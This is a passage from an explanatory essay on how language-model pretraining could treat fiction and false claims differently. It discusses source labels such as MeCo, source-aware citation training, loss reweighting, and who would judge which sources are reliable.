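
The researchers didn't tell the model what the token meant. Both kinds of biography used the same sentence templates, so the model couldn't tell them apart by style, but the token largely solved this problem. An honest paper and a fabricated one with the same kind of abstract and citations pose a similar problem.

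The comparison fails because all the biographies in the experiment were invented, and the "useful" ones differed from the junk only in that their facts recurred. When the junk described only 1,000 people, so that its facts also recurred constantly, it did no harm. By this standard, a popular myth would count as useful text, and a new finding reported in a single paper would count as junk. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that adding website names to real corpora would let models identify knowledge-rich sources on their own. MeCo's results are compatible with this, but a website can be full of frequently repeated claims that are false.

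### Training a model to name its source

If a model could name the document behind an answer, a reader could discount a claim that came from a novel. MeCo doesn't train the model to do this, because the source label comes before the text and its tokens don't count towards the loss.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to name the document its answer came from. They created 100,000 short documents with facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from the surnames of the people in it. The model first trained on all the documents with their identifiers, then on questions about half of them, with answers that ended in the right identifier. The researchers tested it on questions about the other half.

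With one identifier at the start or end of a document, the model seldom cited the right document in the test. With one after every sentence, its first choice was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model without identifiers. But the repeated identifiers added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A method that added less text put the identifier once at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

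Citing sources would be harder with a real corpus. Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, apart from shuffled copies that the model needed to learn to link the fact to its source. In a real corpus, thousands of pages state the capital of Australia, and no single one is the source of a model's answer. The software also restricted the model to existing identifiers, so it couldn't invent a reference. A correct citation shows only where a claim came from, so the reader would still have to judge the source.

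### Sampling, labels and loss weights

A developer who wants to treat fiction differently can act at three points: when choosing how often to sample it, when preparing the input, or when calculating the loss. The third option multiplies the loss on each document d by a weight ω_d:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\omega_d\sum_{i=1}^{K_d} \log p_\theta(x_{d,i} \mid x_{d,<i})$$

A document with a weight of zero has no effect on the model's parameters, and one with a weight of two counts twice as much in the updates as one with a weight of one. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a scheme in which filtering and mixing are special cases of this weighting. A filter gives each document a weight of zero or one, and a mixture gives all the documents in a domain the same weight.

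Loss weights and mixture weights are equivalent on average for a single training step, but not over a whole run. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for each token of mathematics. Doubling the relative loss weight of the mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU from 31.4% to 32.3%. None of the other mixtures they tried improved both scores. Raising a domain's loss weight, unlike raising its share of the mixture, doesn't replace any other text.

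These weights apply to whole domains. Li and colleagues also propose a rule for setting them during training, which makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss. Applied to the perplexities that *Chameleon* reported for arXiv papers and books, 8.31 and 39.23, the rule would give papers about 1.3 times the weight of books because papers are easier to predict. Repetitive advertising would gain weight for the same reason.

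Methods that weight individual documents don't even agree on whether a high loss should raise or lower a document's weight. *DataFlex* describes one that gives more weight to examples with a higher loss. *ToReMi* (2025) also uses the training loss but adjusts the weights of documents by topic, and it notes that a high loss can indicate either a challenging text or a noisy one. A strange but accurate paper and a page of gibberish could both have a high loss, so none of these methods would separate true documents from false ones.

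An older idea in the same overview comes closer. It weights each example by comparing its gradient with the gradient on a small trusted set, and was meant to reduce the influence of mislabelled examples. If the trusted set consisted of verified statements, a document would lose weight if training on it made those statements less probable. But researchers designed this method for classifiers of moderate size, and making the comparison for every document in pre-training takes a lot of compute. It also wouldn't help with claims unrelated to the trusted set. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) says that reweighting can reduce the influence of noisy or deliberately poisoned examples, but this depends on finding a signal that identifies them.

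| Method | Information it needs | What it could do about fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling weight | The genre of each group of documents | Change how much fiction the model trains on |
| Label in the input | A label for each document, and possibly one for each prompt | Keep all the fiction but connect its claims with a kind of source |
| Loss weight | A weight for each document, or a rule for calculating one | Change how strongly each story affects the model |

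Lowering a novel's sampling rate or loss weight makes the model learn less from both its dialogue and its invented history. Penman's module avoids this problem by changing the direction of the update as well as its size. A label could also avoid it in principle, because the novel keeps its full weight and the label gives the model a way to distinguish the novel's claims from those in other texts.

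### What the studies measured

It is unknown whether labels keep those claims apart. MeCo and its two follow-ups measured training speed, benchmark scores and the effects of labels in prompts. Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage, and Khalifa and colleagues measured citation. None of these studies planted a false or fictional claim and tested whether the model treated it as true.

MeCo's result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the closest thing to such a test. MeCo scored 38.5, compared with 35.2 for ordinary training. But ordinary training scored 37.8 with either better-filtered data or 80 billion more tokens, so most of the improvement is possible without labels. If the score counts every question equally, the remaining 0.7 points are about six of the 817 questions. TruthfulQA also mostly covers false claims that people believe, unlike the plot of a novel,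 which few readers take as true.

The failed notices in Slocum and colleagues' experiments are a reason for doubt, but MeCo's labels are used under better conditions. They appear on nearly every document from the start of training, and a large website provides thousands of examples from which the model can learn how that site's text differs from other text. An invented claim on a fiction site would also compete with contrary statements in documents with other labels.

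MeCo's last stage could undo some of this. Stories in the final 10% of training have no labels, so learning to predict them directly makes their claims more probable in unlabelled text, and most prompts are unlabelled. A developer could leave fiction out of that stage or keep labels only on fiction. To test whether either works, researchers could add invented stories under a fiction site's address, then ask the model about their claims using prompts with that address, an encyclopedia's address or no address. If the model rejected the claims only when given the encyclopedia's address, the developer would have to add a label like that to every prompt to protect users.

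### Who would decide what is reliable

Recording a website's address requires no judgment about the site, but labeling its reliability does. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by training models to cite only sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This assumes that someone has already judged those sources.

None of the candidates for rating sources is satisfactory. Ratings organisations cover news outlets and give each site a single rating. A language model can label billions of pages, but the quality scores in the November study come from a classifier that was not designed to check facts. A classifier trained to detect misinformation could have its own bias, as the left- and right-leaning detectors of Feng and colleagues did. If developers rated sources themselves, a few companies would be ranking the world's publishers, probably without disclosing the list. Governments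 would have a conflict of interest when rating their own reports.

Retracted papers are the simplest case, because journals announce retractions. A developer could match papers against a list of retractions and drop them, label them or give them a loss weight of zero. But copies on other websites often lack the retraction notice, and news articles about the original finding stay in the corpus. A paper may also be retracted after the model has trained on it, when changing the label would help only the next model. Labelling is the riskiest of the three options, because the claims in a retracted paper are usually plausible enough to have passed peer review, and plausible claims are the kind that written notices failed to block in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments.

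In disputed science, two careful papers in good journals can reach opposite conclusions. A source label would mark both as reliable, which is fair to the authors but doesn't help the model choose between the conclusions. Rating each claim by majority opinion would treat an open question as settled. In 1930, that method would probably have marked papers supporting continental drift as unreliable. Labels for the date, the type of study and whether the paper had passed peer review would require less judgement and would let a model learn that the question was open.

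A low rating for a whole site would count against an accurate forum post on it. MeCo labels each text with only the website's name, so a historian's careful answer on Reddit gets the same label as a joke about putting glue on pizza. A full web address usually includes the section of the forum, so it can separate a strictly moderated history section from one for jokes. To compare posts within a section, the developer would have only signals such as votes, which measure popularity, or agreement with other sources, which would penalise the one post that corrects a common mistake.
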